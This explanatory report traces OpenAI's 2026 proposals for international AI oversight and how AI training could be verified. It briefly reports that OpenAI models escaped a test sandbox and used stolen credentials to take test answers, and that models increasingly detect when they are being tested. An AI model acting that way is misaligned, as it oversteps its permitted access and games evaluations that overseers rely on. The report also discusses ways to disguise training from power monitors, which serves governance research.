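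Safety campaigners were disappointed to different degrees. Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, told Nolan that people had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that none of this had reached the official outcome. The computer scientist Stuart Russell was glad to see any commitments at all and hoped they would eventually lead to "binding international agreements" under which governments keep their people safe.

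Russell's hope goes further than Altman's remark because it requires governments to bind themselves. But Russell was commenting on the company commitments, and did not say whether he wanted an IAEA-like agency to enforce such agreements.

### Who was in the room

Civil-society critics objected to AI companies' influence over the summit. Alanoca and Okolo report for Brookings that Alondra Nelson, who once held Kratsios's job at the White House, welcomed the decision to open the event to the public. But she complained that the organisers kept civil-society groups out of the main discussions on the fourth day, when Altman gave his keynote and other chief executives spoke. Nelson was speaking on a panel with Hao, the summit's only all-women panel, which was held in a distant room in the last slot of the last day. In Tech Policy Press, Amber Sinha used the Internet Freedom Foundation's survey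 of the agenda to argue that the summit had left little time for questions of power and accountability.

Alanoca and Okolo thought industry claims went unchallenged as a result. Their example was Altman's defence of AI's energy use, in which he said that "it also takes a lot of energy to train a human". They could have said the same of his proposed agency, since nobody asked him on the main stage what it would inspect or whether OpenAI would obey it.

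States govern the IAEA, and the companies that build reactors have no seat on its Board. But if governments designed a similar agency for AI at a meeting like the one in New Delhi, developers would have a much better chance to shape its rules than the people those rules were supposed to protect.

Suspicion of OpenAI's motives grew in April, when the company published a set of economic and social policy ideas that Altman compared to the New Deal. Fortune (2026) quotes Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, who wrote that the ideas required fundamental changes to society and were "not just going to emerge as an organic alternative". He thought publishing them could be read as "comms work". Leicht was not writing about the IAEA proposal, but a new international agency would also need years of political effort, and OpenAI would be more believable if it contributed to that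 effort.

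## How did OpenAI develop the idea after New Delhi?

OpenAI's leaders described five different arrangements for international oversight between May and November 2026. In May, Lehane was willing to include China, but by June the company was talking only about democratic countries. The table compares the five arrangements.

| Version | Members | Leader | Purpose | Means of inspecting or halting work |
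|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehane, 13 May | Countries around the world, including China | United States | Safer, more resilient AI | None described, though national institutes could test models |
| Altman and Pachocki, 8 June | Not stated | Not stated | Reduce catastrophic risk, if necessary by slowing development | None described |
| Altman at the G7, 17 June | Democratic countries | Perhaps the United States | Agree on standards for testing | None described |
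| Altman in the *Financial Times*, 1 July | Governments, independent experts and others | United States | Set standards and share AI with those who follow them | Might deny access to rule-breakers |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | Frontier developers | None named | Keep people in control of AI | Developers stop at agreed limits, with no checker named |

Lehane's version and Altman's two forums are standards bodies, or networks that could become one. The organisation proposed on 8 June and the limits proposed in November are about slowing or stopping work. None of these five proposals is clearly for an inspectorate with the powers OpenAI listed in 2023.

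OpenAI had allowed for this kind of arrangement in *Our principles* in April. The company expected periods when it would have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This goes further than the New Delhi remark because it implies that OpenAI itself might have to wait. But the company did not say who would decide that such a period had begun.

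Some critics received the social and economic policy ideas that OpenAI published the same month more warmly than Anton Leicht did. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, called the document "a real improvement" on earlier ones and liked its suggestions on auditing and incident reporting, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026). He also pointed to Leading the Future, a political action committee that lobbies for policies the AI industry favors. Brockman has been its biggest donor, and Lehane is widely thought to be a force behind it.

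### A US-led body that includes China

On 13 May, hours before Trump began talks with Xi Jinping in Beijing, Lehane told reporters in Washington that OpenAI would support a global governance body for AI, led by the United States and with China as a member. He said it could resemble the IAEA and could be created by connecting CAISI, the US government's AI testing body, with the safety institutes that other countries were setting up. The remarks appear in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story.

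Lehane combined two models that Altman had offered as alternatives in 2024, the IAEA and a network of institutes. Part of the network already exists, so governments could start without a treaty. But the network would not give institutes the right to enter laboratories abroad.

Claims Journal paraphrased Lehane as saying that the IAEA sets safety standards for nuclear energy to prevent weapons proliferation. That merges two of the agency's jobs, because its safety standards are meant to prevent accidents and only its safeguards deal with weapons. A body that only wrote standards would not catch anyone cheating. OpenAI had started to describe the IAEA as a standards body, which matters because most of the company's later versions of the idea were standards bodies.

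Including China was a large change. In his letter to the White House 14 months earlier, Lehane had put China in the tier of countries that should get no American chips or models. Unlike the coalition that Altman proposed in 2024, this body would cover both leading AI powers. The difficulty is that the United States would lead it. No state leads the IAEA, and Lehane did not explain why China would accept a junior position.

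He also said that the United States should require developers to let government researchers evaluate their most advanced models in a classified setting. In March 2025 he had wanted such cooperation to be "purely voluntary". The administration was more cautious than OpenAI and was drafting an executive order that relied on voluntary review. It was unclear whether the White House would accept global guidelines that included China, though the prospects were a little better than when Kratsios spoke in New Delhi. Anthropic's warning that its Mythos model could create a global cybersecurity risk had unsettled policy in Washington, and officials said they would explore a regular channel with China on AI.

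### An organisation that could slow development

Altman and Jakub Pachocki, Sutskever's successor as OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a harder job for the body in an essay that OpenAI published on 8 June. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone* gives the essay's title as "Built to benefit everyone: our plan", though OpenAI's website has also carried it as "Built for broad benefit". They expected that within a few years AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress, and thought that companies and countries would find it hard to escape the pressure to compete.

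They concluded that there should "ultimately" be an international organisation to help coordinate the leading developers and reduce catastrophic risk. One of its goals would be to let the world act together, "including slowing frontier development when needed", so that safety research and society's defences could keep up.

Altman had not said in New Delhi what an agency for "international coordination" would coordinate, and a slowdown is a specific answer to that question. It is also a more drastic purpose than any the IAEA has, since the IAEA does not limit how fast its members build reactors. But Altman and Pachocki did not say who would decide that a slowdown was needed or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. The annual cap on capability growth that OpenAI floated in 2023 would at least not have required a new decision each time.

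The essay came four days after a similar one from Anthropic. In "When AI builds itself", Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. They thought this was leading towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors without people directing each step. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that they would support a pause only if several well-funded competitors in more than one country stopped on the same terms.

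Many reporters made these essays sound like firmer demands than they were. According to the headline on Nolan's article, Anthropic was urging a global pause. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* described an organisation that would "oversee" AI development. It also described Anthropic as in favour of "unilaterally" slowing down, which is nearly the opposite of the condition Anthropic had set.

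ControlAI, a campaign group that wants an international ban on superintelligence, objected the day after OpenAI's essay appeared. It pointed out in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had asked for a slowdown. Anthropic had written only that it would be good for the world "to have the option". ControlAI considered the vagueness deliberate, a way to reassure people who worry about AI while telling investors and enthusiasts that nothing would change. It cited Altman's 2023 and 2025 Senate appearances as an earlier example.

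The essay contains ControlAI's best evidence. Altman and Pachocki listed an automated AI researcher as one of OpenAI's three main goals, and expected that by March 2028 AI systems might do "a significant fraction" of the company's research. They gave no date for the organisation that might slow AI down, although this research would speed it up. They argued that researchers will need AI's help to make enough progress on alignment. But the same systems could also improve AI's capabilities, and the world would then need the organisation sooner.

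The accusation of deliberate deception is harder to prove. A company can't create an international organisation alone, and executives who sincerely wanted one might still write vaguely about it. But they could have stated the conditions under which OpenAI would slow down. Anthropic did state a condition, though a very demanding one, and its credibility was also in question. In February it had dropped its promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said then that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop alone. Anthropic had also filed for a stock-market listing the week before its essay, and Nolan reported suspicions that the warning was partly meant to attract interest.

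### The lunch at Évian

On 17 June, nine days after the June essay, Altman put a much milder idea to heads of government. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democratic economies, were meeting at Évian-les-Bains in the French Alps and had a working lunch with the heads of AI companies that day. Altman spoke first among the executives, according to an OpenAI official quoted in Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Amodei, Hassabis, Alexandr Wang of Meta and Arthur Mensch of Mistral also attended, and the governments of Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea took part in the discussion.

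The press could not attend, but Axios' *New global order* confirmed some of the remarks. Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," and asked for "an international forum for discussion that establishes globally accepted standards for testing". The forum would also provide impartial expert analysis of AI's capabilities and dangers, and give countries a place to cooperate.

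The forum could not inspect developers or slow them down. Altman also said that OpenAI was an American company and would "be governed by the laws of the United States", adding that he respected the sovereignty of the other democracies present. If so, the forum's standards would bind OpenAI only once the United States adopted them. Many international standards work this way, but the arrangement leaves other governments relying on American legislators to protect them from American models.

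The plan no longer included China, which Lehane had wanted to include five weeks earlier. He now told reporters that countries and companies in the room had coalesced around a forum for "the different democratic countries". OpenAI did not explain the change, but the guest list may explain it. A company speaking to the G7 has good reason to talk about democracies. Lehane's earlier comments about China came on the day Trump landed in Beijing, which gave him a reason to mention it.

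The leaders were more immediately concerned about losing access to AI models. A week earlier, the Trump administration had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models because of security fears. Mensch had warned in New Delhi that a foreign supplier could switch off its service, and the US government had now shown that it could do so too. Altman repeatedly heard that governments wanted AI companies to be dependable partners, Axios reported. Lehane hoped that shared standards would help ensure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models".

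Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, according to the OpenAI official. The G20 created that board after the 2008 financial crisis, and Carney chaired it from 2011 to 2018. Finance ministries, central banks and regulators use it to agree on how to keep the financial system stable, and each country then carries out the recommendations under its own law. The board is a much better comparison for Altman's forum than the IAEA is, because the forum, like the board, would have little authority.

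Brookings responded to the lunch in *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). It thought the executives' offer was self-serving, because a company that sells everywhere would prefer one set of rules, but that governments should accept it with two changes. They should include officials and civil society in writing the standards, and make the results enforceable, because otherwise a standard would be "only a suggestion".

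To show that enforcement is possible without a world regulator, Brookings gave two financial examples. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and a country that ignores them can end up on a blacklist that makes it harder to do business abroad. National regulators enforce the Basel III rules on how much capital a bank must hold. (Brookings credits the G7 with creating the committee behind those rules after the 2008 crisis, but the committee dates from 1974.)

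Enforcement in both examples depends on withholding something that a rule-breaker needs. A blacklisted country loses business with foreign banks, and a bank that defies its regulator can lose its licence. An AI standard would therefore need either a national regulator with similar power over developers or a penalty that other countries could impose, but Altman offered neither at Évian.

Brookings also wanted the standards to cover how AI companies behave in the market, including whether they give smaller firms access to computing power. It worried that purely technical standards would give governments cover "to appear to be doing something". That is a fair concern, but a forum that had to settle competition policy as well as safety would take much longer to agree on anything. OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an agency with a narrow mandate was more practical on this point.

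### Access for those who follow the rules

In a *Financial Times* article on 1 July, the day Brookings published its response, Altman called for "a US-led international forum" that would set standards and analyse risks. It would also make AI available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", which would give them some incentive to join. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), government representatives, independent technical experts and others would take part. Altman wrote that the forum could "serve as a governance mechanism over the labs" and protect against commercial pressure to race unsafely.

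He named global aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA as models. The forum resembles the IAEA in an important way that the 2023 proposal did not, because Altman was offering AI in return for compliance, much as the NPT offers help with peaceful nuclear technology. The offer fits what he said in New Delhi about spreading the benefits of AI, and it gives countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

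The incentive would work best on countries that buy AI, which are not the main danger. Losing access to OpenAI's models would hurt a government that relied on them, but not a developer that built its own. To restrain OpenAI or Google, the forum would have to threaten their access to something they need, such as chips or customers. Altman may have had this in mind when he wrote of governing the laboratories, but the exchange he described would mostly constrain the countries that buy from them.

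It is also unclear how a forum could make models available when it doesn't own any. The developers would have to supply them, and the US government could overrule the forum. The Commerce Department's order in June had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and OpenAI had agreed to release its GPT-5.6 models first to partners the government approved. Any access promised by a US-led forum would therefore depend on the US government's willingness to keep the promise.

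SiliconANGLE called enforcement the open question, because outsiders can see little of how a developer trains a model in a data centre. It noted that Altman's forum would be less prescriptive than the rules Amodei wanted, which were closer to those of the US Federal Aviation Administration.

Two weeks later, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) explained how OpenAI expected American law to lead to the forum. He praised California, New York and Illinois for passing similar laws on frontier models. He called this "reverse federalism", in which states copy one another until they have in effect created a national standard. Congress would then write that standard into federal law, and the United States would use it as the basis for a global framework.

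His list of requirements was the firmest OpenAI had published since 2023, and it differed greatly from the voluntary scheme he had proposed in March 2025. He wanted developers of the most capable systems to have independent audits, report serious incidents, meet strong security standards and protect whistleblowers. He also wanted CAISI to lead the testing of the most advanced models, to help prevent harm instead of merely assigning blame afterwards.

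This partly answers the criticism that OpenAI wanted national rules but would not say what they should require, and it restores the second, national stage of the 2023 plan. But the licence Altman recommended to the Senate was still missing. Lehane also warned states against "policy creep" and said they should leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts. ControlAI had already given a less generous explanation for OpenAI's support of state laws, saying the company changed its position once Mythos had made Washington more suspicious of AI. It added that one of the Illinois bills OpenAI endorsed would largely have shielded the company from liability.

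### Pacing the frontier

On 28 July, staff at the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day, including Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

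The laboratory staff who signed did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they wanted to be able to pause at some point, with a third party's support, but did not want a pause now. Altman and Pachocki had taken a similar position in June, but the staff were more candid about the obstacle. An organisation can't coordinate a slowdown unless it can tell whether developers have slowed down, and the signatories thought that no method for checking this was ready.

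The statement carried more weight because two OpenAI models had recently broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the open internet. They used stolen credentials to enter the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, where they took the answers to a test they were being given. Hugging Face contained the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, found it striking that staff of such bitter rivals had agreed on anything.

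In September Amodei publicly urged developers to slow down, warning that AI might advance faster than researchers could understand or control it. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," Altman replied, as quoted in Webindia123's *I love people more* (2026). He supported giving independent evaluators access to AI systems, the closest he came in 2026 to accepting inspectors. Kanchwala reported in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman also backed shared standards and said that pacing did not mean stopping.

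Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’* (2026) pointed out that Altman was now openly at odds with President Trump, who had rejected a broad slowdown because he wanted to keep America's lead over China. Altman's position had also changed since his Senate testimony of May 2025.

But when OpenAI took its case to the United Nations the following week, it again gave the United States the leading role. On 21 September it released proposed international standards, including new ways to track the risk of misalignment, meaning AI that does not do what its developers intend (Curi (2026), in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*). It wanted a US-led global coalition on AI safety, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety*. Reuters' *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026) reported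 that the United States would lead the work on technical standards.

Altman told the Security Council on 23 September that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable, and he called for global standards, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026). Amodei spoke there too. OpenAI wanted the US government to lead the effort, but ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) contrasted the two CEOs' appeals with Trump's continued opposition to a global approach.

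OpenAI did briefly pause the training and testing of its most capable models that month, after another AI agent escaped from a test environment. The company later said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and gave this as a reason for shared rules, arguing that a cautious developer should not have to fall behind.

### How much smarter than people?

On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed such rules in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The paper called for developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers could raise the limits as safety methods and people's own abilities improved, but they would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every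 frontier developer should be willing to say the same.

The limits would apply even to AI that does what people want. "Something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control," they wrote, as quoted in Faisal's (2026) *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*. In 2023, OpenAI wanted research into making superintelligence safe but did not suggest capping how capable a safe one could become. The reasoning also fits Altman's fear of concentrated power, since people who can't understand a system have to trust whoever runs it.

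Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal didn't specify the first limit, name anyone to check that developers respected it, or set a penalty for those who didn't. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy "way of saying there are no limits".

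That criticism is too harsh on the principle, because a limit that rises only after a developer has proved its safeguards can still hold the developer back for years. But Downes is right about the proposal as it stands, because if each company judges its own proof, any of them can raise its limit whenever it likes. To make the limits credible, OpenAI would need something like the independent authority in its 2023 plan, but it left that authority out.

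OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Pachocki had proposed this about a week earlier, along with "common limits" that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. A language model reads text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. A lower score means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 0.5 would score −ln 0.5, or about 0.69.

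Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" when models reached a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but did not know what they would be. He also expected that auditing methods would get worse and that models would more often detect when someone was testing them. His example of a milestone that might let developers go further was a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

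Perplexity has an advantage over the compute threshold that Altman suggested to the Senate in 2023. A developer that learns to train models more efficiently can build a more dangerous model while staying under a compute threshold, but the improvement would show up in the model's perplexity score. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter from the evaluation group METR who made this argument but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing. Mowshowitz thought it a good candidate for one measure among several. He also credited OpenAI with publishing its own scores, which help its competitors.

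This measure is hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in the LessWrong forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two equally good models each score a total of 1,000 units of surprise on the same passage. If one company divides the passage into 1,250 tokens, its model averages 0.8 per token. If the other divides it into 1,600, its model averages about 0.63 and would seem to have passed Pachocki's window already. Developers could fix this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, so the problem is a reason to define the measure carefully but not to abandon it.

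Kaplan (2026) raised more serious objections on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He praised Pachocki's openness, published Anthropic's scores in return and offered to work on shared measures. But he thought perplexity was a poor basis for a limit because it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good results on tasks such as solving problems and writing code.

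凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives the figures behind this. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same pretraining score, but on a combined measure of ability that Anthropic uses, o1 scores 142.5 and GPT-4o scores 127. GPT-4.5 did better than o3 in pretraining but scores lower on the combined measure, at 137 to o3's 149. A limit based on perplexity would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

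Kaplan also argued that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training to make the perplexity score look worse without weakening the model. He said a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he considered more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. Anthropic trains models in thousands of simulated tasks, called reinforcement-learning environments, and had evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

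This last objection is the most important, because the limit could make AI more dangerous even if every developer obeyed it honestly. The figures for o1 and o3 are less damaging, since Pachocki had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan's additions would fit that description. He wanted developers to track a model's overall ability after training, how well it could evade monitoring, and how much it sped up AI research. So OpenAI and Anthropic now agreed that there should be limits, but disagreed about how to measure them.

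### Amodei's and Hassabis's alternatives

Amodei published his own plan on the same day as Altman and Brockman, and it relies on legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the five things that Amodei wanted in any effective law:

- compulsory risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators who work inside the company, with the same kind of access as its employees
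- a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement
- a way to pace the frontier as a whole

The resident evaluators are the nearest thing to IAEA inspectors in any of the companies' 2026 proposals, and they would arguably see more than IAEA staff do on a routine inspection. Amodei also wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed, and he opposed weakening companies' liability for harm. OpenAI had spent much of the previous two years trying to limit what states could do. Mowshowitz agreed with Amodei on both points but thought Anthropic's safety practices were still "woefully inadequate" for a company racing to build superintelligence.

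Amodei's usual comparison with aviation suits this kind of plan. Because the FAA is a national regulator, it can require certification of an aircraft design before airlines use it and can ground aircraft that turn out to be dangerous. Altman also cited aviation, but as an example of international rules. In practice, aviation uses both levels, with a UN agency setting standards and national authorities enforcing them. Altman's forum could set standards for AI, and a regulator like the one Amodei wants could enforce them. Without such regulators, the forum's standards would be voluntary.

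Hassabis's position was somewhere between theirs. At Évian he asked for "a U.S.-led standards body" that would cooperate closely with other democracies, which was almost the same as Altman's forum. In his July paper he went further and proposed a US-led watchdog that would screen the most advanced models. Developers would have to hand over their models for screening, so the watchdog would have some of the testing power that OpenAI proposed in 2023. Lehane called the paper "thoughtful", but he did not say OpenAI would submit its models to the watchdog.

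All three chief executives gave the United States the central role, which is understandable because their companies are there and American officials can compel them to cooperate. But Amodei's evaluators would work under American law, so no Chinese laboratory would have to let them in.

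## What could an AI inspectorate check?

The agency OpenAI described in 2023 and the resident evaluators Amodei wants would both need to find out what a developer was doing without relying on the developer's own account. The IAEA can do this for nuclear material, within limits, because its inspectors can use instruments to weigh and count what they check. AI has rough counterparts to most of the inspectors' tools, but several are weak and some have only been proposed.

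### What nuclear inspectors have to work with

Bomb material is scarce and hard to make. Plutonium hardly occurs in nature, so a government needs a reactor to produce it and a plant to separate it from spent fuel. The IAEA calls 8 kilograms of plutonium a "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. Inspectors use that figure, which is the same in every country and every year, to judge how large a discrepancy matters.

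Material accounting also relies on the fact that a kilogram of plutonium can't be in two places at once. If someone takes it, the store is a kilogram short. Seals, cameras and environmental samples back up the accounts.

| Nuclear safeguards | Nearest AI counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | Advanced AI chips | Companies buy chips by the million for ordinary business |
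| The significant quantity | A threshold of training compute | The same compute buys more capability each year |
| Reactors and enrichment plants | Data centres | A small data centre looks like any other building |
| Plant records | Training records | Inspectors may have to repeat some of the work to check them |
| Seals and cameras | Power meters, network taps and security features in chips | Most are prototypes or designs |
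| Environmental samples | Satellite images, electricity records and whistleblowers | Training leaves no chemical trace |
| Laboratory analysis | Tests of the finished model | A model may recognise a test |

Governments have not agreed on a significant quantity for AI. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Four of the proposals set a limit on training compute that nobody may exceed, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

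Monitoring devices for AI need not meet a higher standard than the IAEA's own equipment. An IAEA seal doesn't stop anyone from opening a container, but it shows if somebody has. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that AI monitoring devices should also aim to reveal tampering, since nobody can make a chip that a determined government could never break into.

### How big is a training run?

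Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, on chips that each deliver an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The sums are short:

- 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 100 days = about 29,000 chips
- 29,000 chips × 1.4 kilowatts each = about 40 megawatts (MW)

These inputs are illustrative but reasonable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, and that compute for the biggest models was growing about fivefold a year. The example is therefore probably smaller than a leading run of late 2026. The chip speed is about 40% of the theoretical peak of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that researchers still use as a unit of measurement. The 1.4 kilowatts is meant to cover each chip's share of the server and the cooling. Koopmanschap and Barten use about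 1 kilowatt, which would cut the total to 29 MW. Newer chips do more work per watt, so a developer with the latest hardware would need fewer chips and less electricity.

A site like this is hard to hide, but the site needed for the same capability gets smaller over time. Developers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so a later model can match an earlier one with less compute. The table shows what the same capability would need if the required compute fell each year to a half, a third or a tenth of the previous year's amount and the chips stayed the same.

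| Years later | Falls to a half | Falls to a third | Falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 chips, 40 MW | 29,000 chips, 40 MW | 29,000 chips, 40 MW |
| 1 | 14,500 chips, 20 MW | 9,600 chips, 13.5 MW | 2,900 chips, 4 MW |
| 2 | 7,200 chips, 10 MW | 3,200 chips, 4.5 MW | 290 chips, 0.4 MW |
| 3 | 3,600 chips, 5 MW | 1,100 chips, 1.5 MW | 29 chips, 0.04 MW |

A third each year may be too slow. The best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is that the compute needed falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also has a median of about ten, from individual estimates that run from 2 to 400, and calls its own method quite unreliable. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives 60. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research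 Institute, whose staff have drafted a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence.)

The table may also exaggerate, because someone with a few hundred chips might gain less than the trend suggests. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), much of the measured improvement comes from a few innovations whose efficiency gains grow with the amount of compute used. In an example Epoch AI gives from that research, replacing an older type of model with the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, made training about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times at 3 × 10¹⁶. But Epoch AI also thinks much of the progress comes from better data, including text written by stronger models, and a small developer can copy such data.

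The largest training runs are growing, while the compute needed to reproduce an older model is shrinking. An inspectorate could therefore fairly easily identify who was building the world's most capable model, but would have much more trouble identifying who was reproducing the best model from two years earlier. If that older model was already dangerous, the inspectorate would have to keep lowering its compute threshold to cover it.

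### Isn't AI just software?

An obvious objection to any IAEA-like body with inspectors is that AI is intangible. A model is a file and an algorithm is an idea, so neither emits radiation that inspectors could detect, as nuclear material does.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the standard reply that frontier training "relies on huge, visible, expensive infrastructure". By 2030 the largest training run might use 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. The supply chain for AI chips is also narrower than the nuclear one. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. For example, the Dutch firm ASML is the only company that makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures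 almost all of those chips.

This was a good answer for the frontier in 2024, and it still is. But Belfield accepted that big gains in efficiency or in spreading training across many sites would weaken it. The estimates above suggest that efficiency, at least, has improved quickly.

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, estimate that satellites can find data centres down to about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. One a tenth of the size can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits into a 12-metre shipping container. In one researcher's test, a program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones.

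Electricity records have the same weakness. The world may have between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, few enough to check one by one, but a site drawing 0.1 MW does not stand out among millions of ordinary commercial customers. If the training run in the example needs a third as much compute each year as the year before, it is still just above the satellite limit after one year and well below it after two.

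Records of chip sales help, but they leave many chips untraced. The research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would be enough for more than thirty of the training runs in the example. Most of these chips probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide, but an inspectorate would have to confirm that.

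The 10 MW limit comes from a single study of public information, and intelligence agencies may do better. A deliberately hidden site would be harder to find, and the study could not rule out one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Tracking new chips from the factory is much easier than searching for old ones, because there are so few factories. If every new chip were registered at the factory, inspectors would only have to search for those already sold. Smuggling is the main threat to such a register. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network, since broken up by US prosecutors, that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in eight months. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, more than would be needed after two years in the example.

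### What is a declared data centre doing?

Finding the building is only half the job. A data centre full of AI chips may be training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one, and an agreement might allow one and restrict the other. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out six largely independent ways to check:

1. security features built into the chips
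2. network taps that record the data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure things such as power use
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. ordinary intelligence work

In July 2025, they judged that the three methods that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation. They judged that the three that rely on hardware needed substantial research, and that until it was done, a determined cheat could probably get round them. In April 2026, Ansari found that no published study had yet measured how often power monitoring raises false alarms. Researchers have since made real progress with power sensors.

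Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded the chip training and running 17 AI models, and doing 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. From five seconds of current readings, their software could distinguish training, running and other work with 97% accuracy, even when the models were new to it. Training is recognizable because, after calculating the model's errors, the chip has to update the model's internal numbers. The speed of the chip's memory limits this step, so the chip briefly draws less power. Running a model to answer questions doesn't involve this step.

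They then tried to fool the software in four ways. Three failed almost completely. The fourth updated only a small part of the model and hid the updates among ordinary use. The software caught it 48% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

In November, Kimpson (2026) took the opposite approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. He recorded the permitted work and flagged anything that differed from it, instead of teaching software what forbidden training looks like. With this method, inspectors wouldn't have to guess how an operator might cheat. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

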